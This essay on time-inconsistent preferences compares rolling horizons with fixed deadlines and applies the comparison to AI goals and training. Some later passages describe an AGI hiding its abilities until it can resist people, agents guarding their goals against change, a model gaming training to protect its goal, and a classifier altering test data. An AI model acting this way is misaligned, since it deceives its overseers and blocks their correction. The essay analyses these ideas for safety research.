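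An agent with a fixed deadline would never pay both fees. With T = 10 it would buy the single unit and keep it, and with T = 11 it would refuse the first offer.

The trader's method depends on what the agent expects. A naive agent that was going to choose between the two rewards itself at step 2 would pay nothing at step 1 to commit to the single unit, because it would expect to take that unit anyway. It accepts the trades above only because it would get the 3 units if it did nothing.

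### Whether foresight helps

A sophisticated agent would refuse the first of these trades. It foresees at step 1 that it will pay to undo the exchange, so it would pay two fees and gain nothing it currently values. If the trader could make the exchange irreversible, the agent would pay for it and get something it currently values.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example in which foresight protects a present-biased consumer too. The consumer has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days, gets logarithmic satisfaction from them, and gives each later day half the weight of the present one. A trader with no competitors can leave a naive consumer with about 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less than it started with for each day. A sophisticated consumer keeps the original amounts.

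However, foresight does not always prevent an agent from making herself worse off. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes an agent called Alice who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She accepts one trade on Monday and another on Tuesday, and ends up with 50 on each day. She would accept both even if she foresaw them, because refusing Monday's offer would not stop her from accepting Tuesday's, and on Monday she would rather make both trades than only the second.

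A similar pair of trades works against an agent with a rolling horizon of ten steps. In this illustration, the agent expects 3 units at step 10 and 3 at step 11. At step 1, a trader offers an extra 0.5 units at step 10 in return for 2 of the units at step 11. At step 2, whether or not the agent accepted the first offer, the trader offers an extra 1.1 units at step 11 in return for 1 unit at step 10.

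| Trades the agent accepts | Units at step 10 | Units at step 11 | Value seen from step 1 | Value seen from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First only | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Second only | 2 | 4.1 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

At step 2 the agent gains 0.1 by accepting the second offer, whether or not it accepted the first. A sophisticated agent knows this at step 1, so it sees that it can end only with a value of 2 or 2.5. It accepts the first offer to get 2.5, and ends with less at both steps than it started with.

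Laibson's sophisticated consumer avoids exploitation because it starts with 2 units for the second day and 1 for the third. That is already the division it will prefer when the second day comes, so a trader can gain nothing from it then. Alice and the ten-step agent start with divisions that their later selves will give something up to change. They could protect themselves only by binding those later selves.

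### What the trader needs

Callender objects in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that to exploit an agent, someone must know that it will change its mind and at what prices. People seldom meet anyone like that, so it may be reasonable for them to assume that they won't. In the example with the two fees, the trader must know the exact length of the window. If the window is nine steps long, neither reward counts at step 1, and the agent won't pay to exchange one for the other. If it is eleven steps long, both rewards count and the agent keeps the 3 units.

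The trader must also still be there when the agent changes its mind. If the rewards come at steps 10 and 15, the reversal happens at step 6, when the window first reaches step 15. If the rewards are ten or more steps apart, there is no reversal to exploit, because the first reward has passed before the second enters the window.

These requirements make exploitation less likely without ruling it out. A patient trader could find the length of the window by making offers at different steps and noting which ones the agent accepts. Callender also points out that weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 differ so little from the geometric weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 that nobody may ever offer a bet that exploits the difference. This point applies less to a rolling horizon, because a unit just past the edge goes from no value to full value in one step.

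Competition between traders gives better protection. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium, where no single trader can dictate prices, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what the consumer began with. The theorem also requires separable preferences, a condition met by any goal that adds up weighted outcomes step by step. It holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, even if those beliefs are false.

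The theorem works because rival traders undercut each other. In Laibson's three-day example, competing traders would let the naive consumer exchange 3, 2 and 1 units for 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the first day and switch back on the second, at no loss. If trading itself has a cost, however, Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, find that a Dutch book is plausible only if agents mispredict their own behaviour. A naive agent that keeps exchanging one reward for another would pay that cost each time.

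An agent can avoid a Dutch book and still do badly. In Laibson's second example, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and, after trading at competitive prices, ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6 units, but the consumer is worse off as judged on each day. This happens even to a sophisticated consumer, who on the first day cannot stop the second day's self from trading away units meant for the third.

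Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, find a similar problem with loans. Borrowers in their model plan to repay early, but when the time comes they give later repayments too little weight. Lenders offer a contract with cheap early repayment, which attracts these borrowers, and an expensive option to delay, which they end up choosing. Competition leaves the lenders with no profit, yet the borrowers still underestimate the cost of the loan and, under mild assumptions, borrow too much. This happens however slightly they underestimate their own inconsistency. Borrowers who fully foresee their inconsistency avoid the problem by choosing a contract that commits them to a repayment schedule.

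### A loss with no trader

An agent can also end up worse off without anyone exploiting it. Suppose that at every step it can take 1 unit, but if it does, it loses 10 units at the next step. An agent with a one-step horizon cares only about the current step, so it always takes the unit. It nets 1 at step 1 and −9 at every later step, whereas it would have netted 0 at every step by never taking the unit.

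Foresight makes no difference here, because even if the agent knows at step 1 exactly what will follow, nothing after step 1 matters to it. At step 2 it can no longer prevent the loss of 10, but taking another unit reduces its net loss to 9. At each step the agent would prefer to have held back at the step before, but it has no reason to hold back for the sake of the next.

The selves could not settle this conflict by bargaining, even if they could communicate. The first self would give up a unit by holding back, and there is no earlier self to compensate it. Every later self would benefit from its predecessor's restraint but can offer nothing in return, since the predecessor's step is over. The two selves in the table above have better prospects, because both would do better if both refused.

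Whether the agent has lost anything depends on which standard applies. Over the first 100 steps its total is −890, compared with 0 for restraint, but that total gives every step equal weight, which the agent never does. It has gained one unit by the standard it has at step 1, but by the standard it has at any later step, it is 9 units worse off because of a choice it can no longer change. The conclusion that the agent as a whole has lost requires assuming that it has interests beyond what it wants at each moment. That assumption is natural for a person who will suffer every one of those losses, but much less obvious if the units are coats sold.

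The example is also weaker evidence against inconsistency than it first appears, because a consistent agent can suffer the same losses. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.05 counts a loss of 10 at the next step as only 0.5, so it takes the unit every time. Callender similarly describes a steep geometric discounter who spends a fortune in a wild weekend and regrets it on Monday morning. In both cases the harm comes from caring very little about later times.

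An agent with a longer window suffers the same kind of loss when the harm falls just beyond that window. Suppose taking one unit means losing 10 units ten steps later. An agent with a ten-step rolling horizon takes a unit at every step, so it nets 1 at each of the first ten steps and −9 at each step after that. An agent with a fixed deadline at step 100 takes nothing through step 90, then takes a unit at each of the last ten steps. Its losses fall at steps 101 to 110, when it no longer cares about anything. They may matter a great deal to other people, but no later self of this agent has reason to regret them.

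### Psychological closeness and the geometric standard

Parfit suggested a justification for caring less about one's distant future. On his view, people's special concern for their future selves comes partly from the number of direct psychological links between their present and future selves, such as memories and lasting character traits. These links usually become fewer with time, so it can be rational for concern to fade with them. Ahmed considers this the most promising defence of discounting, and argues that it supports a kind of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation.

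His argument depends on some links lasting longer than others. Suppose half of Alice's links are memories, of which she loses 50% a day, and half are character traits, of which she loses 20% a day. After one day 65% of the links remain, after two days 44.5%, and after three days about 32%. A unit of well-being two days from now is therefore worth 0.68 units tomorrow, while a unit three days from now is worth 0.72 units the day after tomorrow. The rate of decline slows because the short-lived links go first, just as a mixture of two radioactive elements decays more slowly once most of the less stable one has gone.

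Alice's weights are therefore not geometric. If she applies the same list each day, she is inconsistent over time, and a trader can offer her a pair of trades that together leave her worse off. Ahmed shows that the same is true if she also gives some fixed weight to simply being the same person. He treats exploitability as a reason to call her preferences irrational, not as proof that they are.

The same defence could support a rolling horizon only in the odd case where every link to the future lasted exactly N steps and then broke. Even then, the agent would be exploitable. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski doubts that closeness matters in this way. He imagines that Jekyll needs a painful operation and will take a pill that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it afterwards.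 Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation, even though he is less closely linked to the person who would suffer for two hours.

Alice could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient as she gets older, at exactly the rate needed to keep her ranking of any two dates the same. Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory because it is hard to see why the length of her past should affect how much she cares about next week. His objection counts against some fixed deadlines on concern for one's own welfare, but it has little force when the deadline comes with a task, because the date is then part of what someone has asked the agent to do.

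Callender argues against the broader view that rational people must discount geometrically. He notes that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the formula in its modern form in 1937, gave no argument that people ought to follow it and disavowed any connection with welfare. Before rejecting the standard, Callender makes the best case he can for it. In that case, dynamic consistency is justified because people who lack it can be exploited, and time invariance because mere position in time is arbitrary. By Halevy's result, the two together imply stationarity, which leads to geometric weights given some more general assumptions about preferences.

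This argument would rule out fixed deadlines as well as rolling horizons, because a fixed deadline is not time invariant. Someone who accepts only the part of the argument about consistency can keep the fixed deadline.

Callender rejects both halves. He argues that time is hard to separate from things that accompany it and plainly matter, such as ageing and a limited lifespan. He also argues against consistency, both because he has doubts about exploitation and because people's tastes, knowledge and values change. Someone who bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier would seem strange, not rational. But the argument from change does little to justify a rolling horizon, because between steps 1 and 2 the agent learns nothing unexpected and acquires no new tastes, and it could have predicted at step 1 exactly what it would prefer at step 2.

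### Whether reason binds a person across time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden attacks the last premise of the exploitation argument. He argues that for judging rationality, two stages of one person's life are related in much the same way as stages of two different people. He claims that the attitudes people ought to have at a given time do not depend directly on the attitudes they have at other times, and that their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about anybody else's.

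One of Hedden's arguments uses puzzle cases about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman, destroys her body and creates two exact copies of her in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman. He thinks we can work out what each copy should believe from her present evidence without settling that question. If so, the rules of rationality should not refer to personal identity.

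Hedden discusses beliefs, but his reply to Dutch books also applies to preferences. He compares Dutch books to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. The pair of trades in the table has this structure. Accepting is better for the agent at step 1 whatever it does at step 2, and better at step 2 whatever it did at step 1. But by both standards, accepting both trades is worse than refusing both. Few people would call either prisoner irrational for this reason alone, and Hedden sees no reason to judge two stages of one person differently.

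One might object that prisoners don't care about each other, while people care about their future selves. Hedden answers that any concern people ought to have for their future selves should already be part of their present preferences. An agent with a ten-step horizon cares about steps 2 to 10 both at step 1 and at step 2, so its selves at those two steps disagree only about step 11.

Podgorski (2016) notes that Sarah Moss sympathises with Hedden's project. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni draws on that project to deny that rationality requires dynamic consistency or immunity to Dutch books spread over time.

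Defenders of rules that apply across time reply that much of what agents do takes time. Podgorski holds that the basic rules of rationality govern processes such as reasoning, not states at a moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one rule across time, which tells people to fill in the details of their partial plans. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* emphasises that opportunities and time to think are scarce and that preferences can be unstable, so agents have to take partial steps at the right times and in the right order.

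A follower of Hedden can accept that such rules are useful but still say that they matter only because they help people have better attitudes at particular times. An agent with a rolling horizon can often follow these rules. If a project begins and ends within the agent's current window, and nothing beyond the window competes with it, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

The time-slice view may also be stricter than it looks. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* discusses a student called Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, for no particular reason, and so never finishes her degree. Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with constantly switching beliefs is that each body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, so someone who switches without new evidence must be wrong at one time or another. If evidence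 also settled which preferences are rational, the same reasoning would apply to a rolling horizon. At step 1 the agent prefers one complete course of events to another, and at step 2 it reverses that ranking, having learned only that a step has passed. At least one ranking would then be mistaken. Most people doubt that evidence settles preferences so completely, and they can regard both rankings as permissible.

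Podgorski's later survey distinguishes biases that depend on where the present is, as a rolling horizon does, from biases that don't, such as a special dislike of pain on Mondays. A fixed deadline is a bias of the second kind. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in the arguments that apply only to the first kind, and suggests that the case against both kinds may be only that they are arbitrary. If he is right, a rolling horizon is no more irrational than an unexplained fixed deadline.

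Even if the charge of irrationality fails, a rolling horizon has practical disadvantages. An agent with one can end up with less than it could have had, by the standard of every one of its selves, if it meets a trader who knows its window and has no competitors. It can also do badly without a trader if large losses lie just beyond the window. The agent also doesn't need a theory of rationality to object to its own future choices. At step 1, an agent with a ten-step horizon wants its later self to take the single unit at step 10, and it would give up anything worth up to that unit for a commitment its later self could not undo.

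## What an agent would turn its own time limit into

An agent that could rewrite its own goal would not have to make commitments one at a time. Suppose an agent with a rolling horizon of ten steps gains this power at step 1. It can give its later selves any weights it likes, and they will act on them from then on. The weights it would choose follow from the definitions of the two time limits.

At step 1 the agent ranks plans by their total reward over steps 1 to 10, so it wants each later self to make that total as large as possible. A later self that gave some weight to step 11 would sometimes sacrifice reward at step 10 to get more at step 11, and one that cared more about step 5 than step 6 would sometimes take one unit at step 5 over slightly more at step 6. To rule out every such choice, the later selves must have a fixed deadline at step 10, which means caring equally about each remaining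 step up to step 10 and not at all about anything after it.

By the same reasoning, an agent that gains the power to rewrite its goal at step k would set a deadline at step k+N−1, which is step 59 if k = 50 and N = 10. The result depends on when the agent gains this power, because it makes its current window permanent. In the coat example, an agent that rewrites its goal at step 1 will take the one coat at step 10, while an agent that rewrites its goal at step 2 will take the three coats at step 11.

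Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe the same move for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person. Their AGI starts with hyperbolic weights, giving 1/(1+t) to a reward t periods ahead and counting t afresh from each new period. After it rewrites its goal, it uses 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. Adding m keeps each date at the weight it had on the day of the rewrite. The same correction turns "the next ten steps" into "the next ten steps, minus those that have already passed", which is a start-anchored deadline. Donald Hobson reached this conclusion in a comment on Krueger's post, writing that an agent caring only about the next hour will create a subagent that cares only about the first hour after its own creation.

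The new goal is bounded in time. Under its original goal, the agent would have started to care about step 1,000 when it reached step 991. If it rewrites the goal at step 1, it never will, so removing the inconsistency shortens the period the agent will ever care about.

A rewrite can be worth a lot to the self that makes it. In the earlier example, the agent had a stock of 100 units, but by its weights at step 1, its actual behaviour was only as good as having 62 units and keeping to its first plan. It would therefore give up as many as 38 units for the power to install a deadline. If the power were due at step 5, the self at step 1 would foresee a deadline at step 14 and might give up units to get the power sooner, or to block it. It would not care about getting or blocking a power due at step 50.

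### After the deadline

At step 1 the agent doesn't care what its later selves do from step 11 onwards, so the derivation doesn't determine their goal for those steps. The agent might install only a deadline at step 10, and its later selves would then be indifferent between all plans once that step had passed. But if it took less effort, the agent might change its goal only for steps 2 to 10 and let the old rolling horizon return at step 11. The self at step 11 would then look ahead to step 20, install a deadline there, and leave the self at step 21 to do the same.

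Such an agent would care only about rewards in its current block of ten steps, and would start to care about the next block only when the current one ended. It would therefore never reverse a strict preference between two rewards that were both still to come. An agent with a one-step horizon is consistent in the same way, and the two share a weakness. At step 10, the agent with ten-step blocks would take one unit of reward even if that meant losing ten units at step 11.

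An outsider might also choose the agent's goal for after the deadline, from step 11 onwards. The agent would agree to this in return for any reward, however small, that arrived by step 10.

Unlike a rolling horizon, a fixed deadline requires the agent to know the time. Hobson joked that, aeons later, the agent that cared only about its first hour would have taken over the universe and be spending everything on time travel and worrying that its clock was wrong. The worry about the clock has a serious basis. Suppose the agent's deadline is step 10, and it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that step 10 has not yet passed. Nothing it does matters to it in the other 999 cases, so it will act entirely on the remaining one, and it would retire only if it were certain that the deadline had passed.

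Miller and Yampolskiy point out that relativity complicates time limits. Less time passes for a system that travels close to the speed of light or stays near a black hole, so an agent's later self could change how much time had elapsed for it. Two copies of one agent could also disagree if one travelled fast to another solar system. An agent that sets itself a deadline therefore has to specify which clock the deadline uses.

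### Learned geometric weights

Strotz expected people to move towards geometric weights instead. He supposed that most of us are "born" with weights that favour the near future too heavily, and that parents and social pressure teach us to replace them. In some people this training changes their tastes, and they lose any wish to bind their later selves. Others learn only to behave as though they had geometric weights. They sometimes follow their original weights in splurges and binges, and they still prefer to bind themselves when they can.

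Geometric weights are time-invariant as well as time-consistent, so an agent using them can follow the same rule every day without a clock. An agent that replaced its rolling horizon with geometric weights would also care somewhat about every later step.

An agent with a rolling horizon would not choose geometric weights for its later selves. With γ = 0.9, they would use up the stock just as they would have without a rewrite, so the self at step 1 would gain nothing. A deadline would give it the steady 10 units it wants. In the coat example, later selves with geometric weights would still take the three coats at step 11.

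This objection does not apply to Strotz's account, because other people make the change, and they may have their own reasons for wanting someone to be steady. But these teachers still need a way to choose γ, and Strotz did not claim to have one. He asked whether the new weights should match the slope of the old ones at the present, as in his planning rule, and why that value would be right.

Strotz also doubted that any one self had the authority to decide for the others. He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the yearly income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies. The current head could put the income into an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he prefers while he still can. Strotz suggested trusting people to plan the rest of their lives, provided the plan starts a couple of years from now. That suits people with present bias, because they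 treat distant dates fairly evenly. It would not help an agent with a ten-step window, which at step 1 has no preferences about what happens at step 100.

### Whether tomorrow's horizon becomes today's

Cohen and Elliott's argument about investors leads to a horizon with no end. By this argument, the ten-step agent at step 1 must take rewards at step 11 into account, because they will affect what it does at step 2. It might then as well extend its horizon to step 11, and by the same reasoning to step 12 and beyond.

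To "take a reward into account" can mean to predict how it will affect somebody's choice or to care about it. A chess player considers the opponent's wish to win before every move without sharing that wish. In the coat example, a self at step 1 that predicts its successor's interest in the three coats looks for a way to stop the successor from taking them, and doesn't begin to want them itself.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent values its later selves' satisfaction by their own standards. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, defend a similar premise about people. They imagine someone who has won a trip to Hawaii that takes place in two weeks. Next week, that person's well-being will already reflect the coming trip. If today's self considers only what next week's self will consume that week, it wrongly treats next week's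 self as short-sighted. Galperti and Strulovici conclude that people who look ahead properly care about each later self's overall well-being, including that self's concern for what comes later still.

With this premise, concern does spread past any window. Suppose each self cares about the reward at its own step and gives a weight of 1/2 to the next self's overall well-being. The next self does the same, so a reward two steps ahead has a weight of 1/4, a reward three steps ahead has 1/8, and so on. The agent therefore puts geometric weights on every later step, even though each self cares directly about only the next one.

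In that case Cohen and Elliott would be right that the problem disappears. But Galperti and Strulovici prove that, for an agent with time-invariant preferences, it disappears only in cases like this. If each self also cares directly about any self beyond the next, the agent is inconsistent over time. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/2 to the next self's well-being and 1/4 to that of the self after. A reward one step ahead then has a weight of 1/2, and so does a reward two steps ahead, because 1/4 comes through the next self (1/2 × 1/2) and 1/4 comes directly. So at step 1 the agent values a unit at step 2 and a unit at step 3 equally, but at step 2 it values the later unit only half as much as the earlier one.

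Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, explain the pattern with the example of a family. A grandmother cares about her granddaughter both directly and through her son's well-being, which includes his concern for his daughter. She therefore thinks her son should pass on more to his daughter than he wants to, although in his place she would keep just as much for herself. Because the inconsistency comes from caring about more of one's descendants, Galperti and Strulovici consider it weak grounds for calling anyone irrational.

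A rolling horizon behaves similarly when the premise is added. Suppose the ten-step agent keeps its window and also gives a weight of 1/2 to its next self's overall satisfaction. With the contributions of all its selves added up, a unit at step 10 has a weight of about 2 at step 1, and a unit at step 11 has a weight of about 1. At step 2, each has a weight of about 2. If the agent is offered 1 unit at step 10 or 1.5 units at step 11, it plans at step 1 to take the 1 unit, but at step 2 it prefers the 1.5 units. The agent now cares about rewards beyond its window, but its preferences can still reverse when a reward enters the window.

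The definition of a rolling horizon doesn't require an agent to value its later selves' satisfaction. A goal of selling as many coats as possible in the next ten days doesn't include the seller's later contentment. An agent that did value its later selves' satisfaction, and could rewrite their goals, might find it easier to give them goals they could readily satisfy than to extend its horizon.

### An agent that already has a deadline

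Consistency gives an agent with a fixed deadline no reason to change its goal, because its later selves will already have the weights it wants. The agent would also refuse an extension. If its deadline moved from step 10 to step 20, a later self would take three coats at step 11 instead of one at step 10, and the present self would lose the only coat it cares about.

The agent therefore has some reason to protect its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some aims are useful for achieving almost any final goal. Keeping the final goal intact is one of them. A system that wants to make paperclips will by default want to prevent anyone from tampering with that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else.

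A deadline limits an agent's reason to resist change. An agent with a deadline at step 10 has no reason to resist a change that takes effect at step 11, even if it learns of the change at step 1. At step 9, only two steps of reward are at stake.

To guard a goal, an agent also needs reason to be confident that its later versions will keep it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines the conditions under which an agent's properties carry over to later versions. Earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some standard ran into difficulties with Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a system can prove about its own proofs. Demski and colleagues avoid this obstacle by studying agents that weigh probabilities instead.

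Consistency would not push an agent to drop its deadline, but training might, or the agent might decide on reflection that the date is arbitrary. That decision would matter to the agent only if it already wanted to have reasons for its goals. An agent that cares only about coats sold by step 10 would value reflection only as a way to sell more coats by then. A fundraiser whose employer had set a deadline of 31 March could find more reason to change the date, because thinking about the employer's purpose might show that a later date would serve that purpose better.

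### Whether agents would correct themselves

The derivation of the deadline assumes an agent that foresees the conflict with its later selves and can end it. A naive agent expects its later selves to carry out its plan, so it has no reason to rewrite anything. *Coherence pressure* is any process that tends to remove conflicts within an agent's preferences, whether through losses to exploiters, training or the agent's own self-correction. Researchers disagree about how strong it would be in real systems.

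Krueger uses "convergent rationality" to mean that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. In one of Krueger's examples, a program that learns to classify data could get a perfect score by changing its test data so that every item belonged to the same class. In Krueger's experience, such programs don't do this even when they can. Under a strong version of the thesis, they would start doing it if they had enough capacity and enough pressure to score well.

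Krueger suspects that the strong version is wrong, and that an imperfectly rational agent can improve itself only up to a limit. Krueger compares this to counting, since nobody reaches infinity by adding one. Krueger also notes that developers can choose to make a system short-sighted, which could keep a capable system safe. This is risky because systems sometimes get around the limits of their design without changing their own code. For example, researchers at OpenAI believed that a simulated robot whose controller had no memory sometimes used its arms to store information.

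Shah accepts the convergent rationality thesis only for systems that already pursue goals, and gives Google Maps as an example of one that doesn't. Supporters of the thesis often appeal to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Shah considers the theorem empty in this setting, and Krueger agrees that even strict rule-following fits some contrived utility function. Shah expects advanced systems to pursue goals mainly because people will build them to.

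Even an agent with a strong tendency to correct itself would keep some of what is unusual about a rolling horizon. The self at step 1 objects to the end of the window moving, so it has a reason to fix the end in place, but it doesn't object to the window being short and has no reason to lengthen it. Hobson similarly expected agents to remove some kinds of irrationality and keep others. In another comment on Krueger's post, Abram Demski urged caution, arguing that even a 1% chance that the thesis is true has most of the practical implications of its being true. On that view, a developer who relies on a system staying short-sighted needs strong evidence that it will.

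Miller and Yampolskiy expect that an AGI whose goals emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have preferences that are inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting the future produce such preferences. They count the possible discounting formulas but don't consider which ones designers or training would tend to produce. They deny that such an AGI would be irrational by economists' standards, but argue that it could not be content with its later selves' choices, because if it preferred its future preferences to its present ones, it would already hold those future preferences.

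Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why the AGI might still leave its goal alone, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing its goal. It may want to hide its ability to make the change until it is strong enough to resist people. It may also be in a hurry, because the universe is expanding and every nanosecond it spends changing its goal puts some distant resources permanently out of reach.

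These last two reasons apply to an agent with a very long horizon. If an agent with a ten-step window puts off the rewrite for ten steps, the rewrite achieves nothing the agent wanted at the start, and by then the agent would install a different deadline.

Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that the AGI could use *precommitment*, an action now that removes or penalises options its later self would otherwise take. It might make its later self less intelligent or less well informed, so that the later self would trust the earlier one's judgement over its own. They add that this would fail if the later self faced too many situations for the earlier one to give instructions about. Strotz thought uncertainty also explains why people don't precommit more often, since they will pay to keep their options open. Rewriting the goal avoids much of this difficulty, because a later self with a deadline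 at step 10 can apply that deadline in situations nobody foresaw.

### The timing problem

All these arguments assume that an agent has a reason to make its later selves serve its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires it to do so. Their argument concerns *means-rationality*, the requirement to take the necessary means to one's goals.

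Southan and colleagues give the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Suppose she doesn't press the button but spends the first day painting, so she is working towards the goal she has. On the second day she does nothing about the wall, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never irrational in this sense.

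Critics reply that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall painted and knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal, so pressing the button is a necessary means to something she wants. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal that they won't have when the failure comes. This answer is not convincing, because means-rationality requires people to take the necessary means to their goals, and Marian neglects one while she still has the goal.

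The dispute affects predictions less than it might seem to. Southan says that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational, though not required. An agent that ranks all its options by V(k), the value of each plan under its weights at step k, will also use V(k) to rank the option of rewriting its goal. If a deadline at step 10 leads to more reward by step 10, the agent will install it, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to refrain.

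An agent might instead judge each future step by the goal it will have at that time, which is close to what Nagel's argument about timeless reasons implies. It would then no longer have a rolling horizon or any other time limit.

### Cooperation between selves

An agent's selves might also cooperate without changing their goals. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats the selves as separate parties that may cooperate or come into conflict. The stock of 100 units shows roughly what they could gain. The following figures are again illustrative and assume there is no final step.

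Without cooperation, each self uses a tenth of what remains, which the self at step 1 values as much as a steady 6.2 units a step for ten steps. If every self used 2/11 of what remained (about 18%), the first self would value the result as much as a steady 7.4 units. Every later self would also prefer this rule from then on, given the stock it had inherited. A deadline at step 10 would give the first self 10 units a step, so cooperation closes about a third of the gap between 6.2 and 10.

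Each self will use 2/11 if it believes that any lapse would make all later selves go back to using a tenth. But a self that expects the others to use a tenth whatever it does will also use a tenth, so trust and distrust are both self-sustaining. The threat to go back to a tenth is also weak, because after a lapse the later selves would do better to forgive it and return to 2/11. A self that expects forgiveness will use a tenth while the others use 2/11, which is worth about 7.6 units a step to it.

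An agent can also cooperate because it is uncertain which self it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a game in which two players can cooperate or defect, and each knows that their actions may be swapped. On average, each player gets 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and −1 if neither does, so even a player that cares only about its own immediate result will cooperate.

Similar uncertainty would protect the ten-step agent from the pair of trades that left it worse off at both steps. If the agent didn't know which step it had reached and had to give the same answer to both offers, it would refuse both. An agent that can tell the time or recognise the offers lacks this protection.

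Selves that are close in time can cooperate most easily because their windows overlap most. The windows at steps 1 and 2 share nine steps, while those at steps 1 and 11 share none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* remarks that inconsistency may be inevitable for a person so fragmented over time that no large concern lasts. The ten-step agent is less fragmented than this between consecutive steps, but its selves at steps 1 and 11 could cooperate only through the selves in between, each of which would have to trust the next.

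## Which time limits AI training could produce

AI systems get their goals from training, and developers cannot directly write in the goal they want. Developers score a model's behaviour, and the model ends up with some goal that led it to behave well enough. Training will produce a time limit on that goal only if the limit improves the score or comes along with something else that does.

### Why a goal might have no limit

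Carlsmith's main reason for expecting goals that outlast the episode is that adding a time limit to a goal takes extra work. Suppose developers train a model on maths problems and allow five minutes for each. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for the model to learn, and it doesn't expire after five minutes. The developers would have to do something more to make the model indifferent to later solutions, and they may not know how. Some won't want to, because they are trying to build a model that pursues long-term aims.

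On the other hand, training penalizes any model that gives up reward inside the episode for something later. Carlsmith imagines that the maths model spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it has calculated that this makes a solution more likely. The letter earns no reward, so training discourages such letters. Merely thinking about the next century also takes effort that the model could have put into the problem.

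This penalty applies only when the two aims conflict. A model that wants the problem solved eventually, and sees that solving it now is best, is not penalized for caring about next year. Carlsmith suggests that developers could create the conflict on purpose, by offering a model gold coins during the episode or more afterwards and training it not to wait. He expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants gold coins over all time may take the coins on offer now to protect its goal, which would leave no behavior for training to correct.

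Carlsmith also considers a model that starts with a mix of habits and impulses and settles on a goal only when it reflects on what it really wants. That reflection could lead it to drop any time limit on that goal, just as some people come to care about the far future after studying ethics. He gives this comparison little weight, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

A goal can also be limited to the episode without mentioning time. For example, a model's goal might be to give a user an honest answer and include nothing about what the answer leads to.

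### Model time and calendar time

Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, but a model might instead measure time in simulation steps, words read and written, or the number of times it can run its own network before it has to answer. None of these has a fixed relation to calendar time, since training may stop and restart, a simulation may run at different speeds, and a user may take a week to reply. Carlsmith gives the example of a personal assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes because training allows no more.

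He thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a goal that stays within the episode must also stay within a particular period of calendar time. The inference seems weaker when the limit is a number of actions counted from the start of the task. If every episode ends at the hundredth click, a limit of 100 clicks ends with the episode, however long the clicks take. The mismatch matters more after training, when 100 clicks that took three minutes in a simulation might take three months in an office where each click needs someone's approval.

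A budget of 100 clicks can also be either kind of limit. The assistant might learn to care about the first 100 clicks of a task, which is a start-anchored deadline, or always about the next 100, which is a rolling horizon.

### How far a rolling horizon reaches past the episode

In an episode of 100 steps, a rolling horizon of N steps first extends past the end of the episode at step 102−N, which is step 82 for a 20-step horizon and step 2 for a 100-step horizon. At step 60, the 100-step horizon runs to step 159, so 59 of the 100 steps that the agent cares about fall after the episode ends.

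| Limit on the goal | First step at which later outcomes count | Steps after the episode that count at step 60 | At step 82 | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling horizon, N = 100 | 2 | 59 | 81 | 99 |
| Rolling horizon, N = 20 | 82 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Rolling horizon, N = 1 | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline at step 100 | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline at step 120 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An AI whose deadline is the end of the episode never cares about what happens afterward, but if training has put the deadline slightly too late, then throughout the episode the AI also cares about the same short period after it ends.

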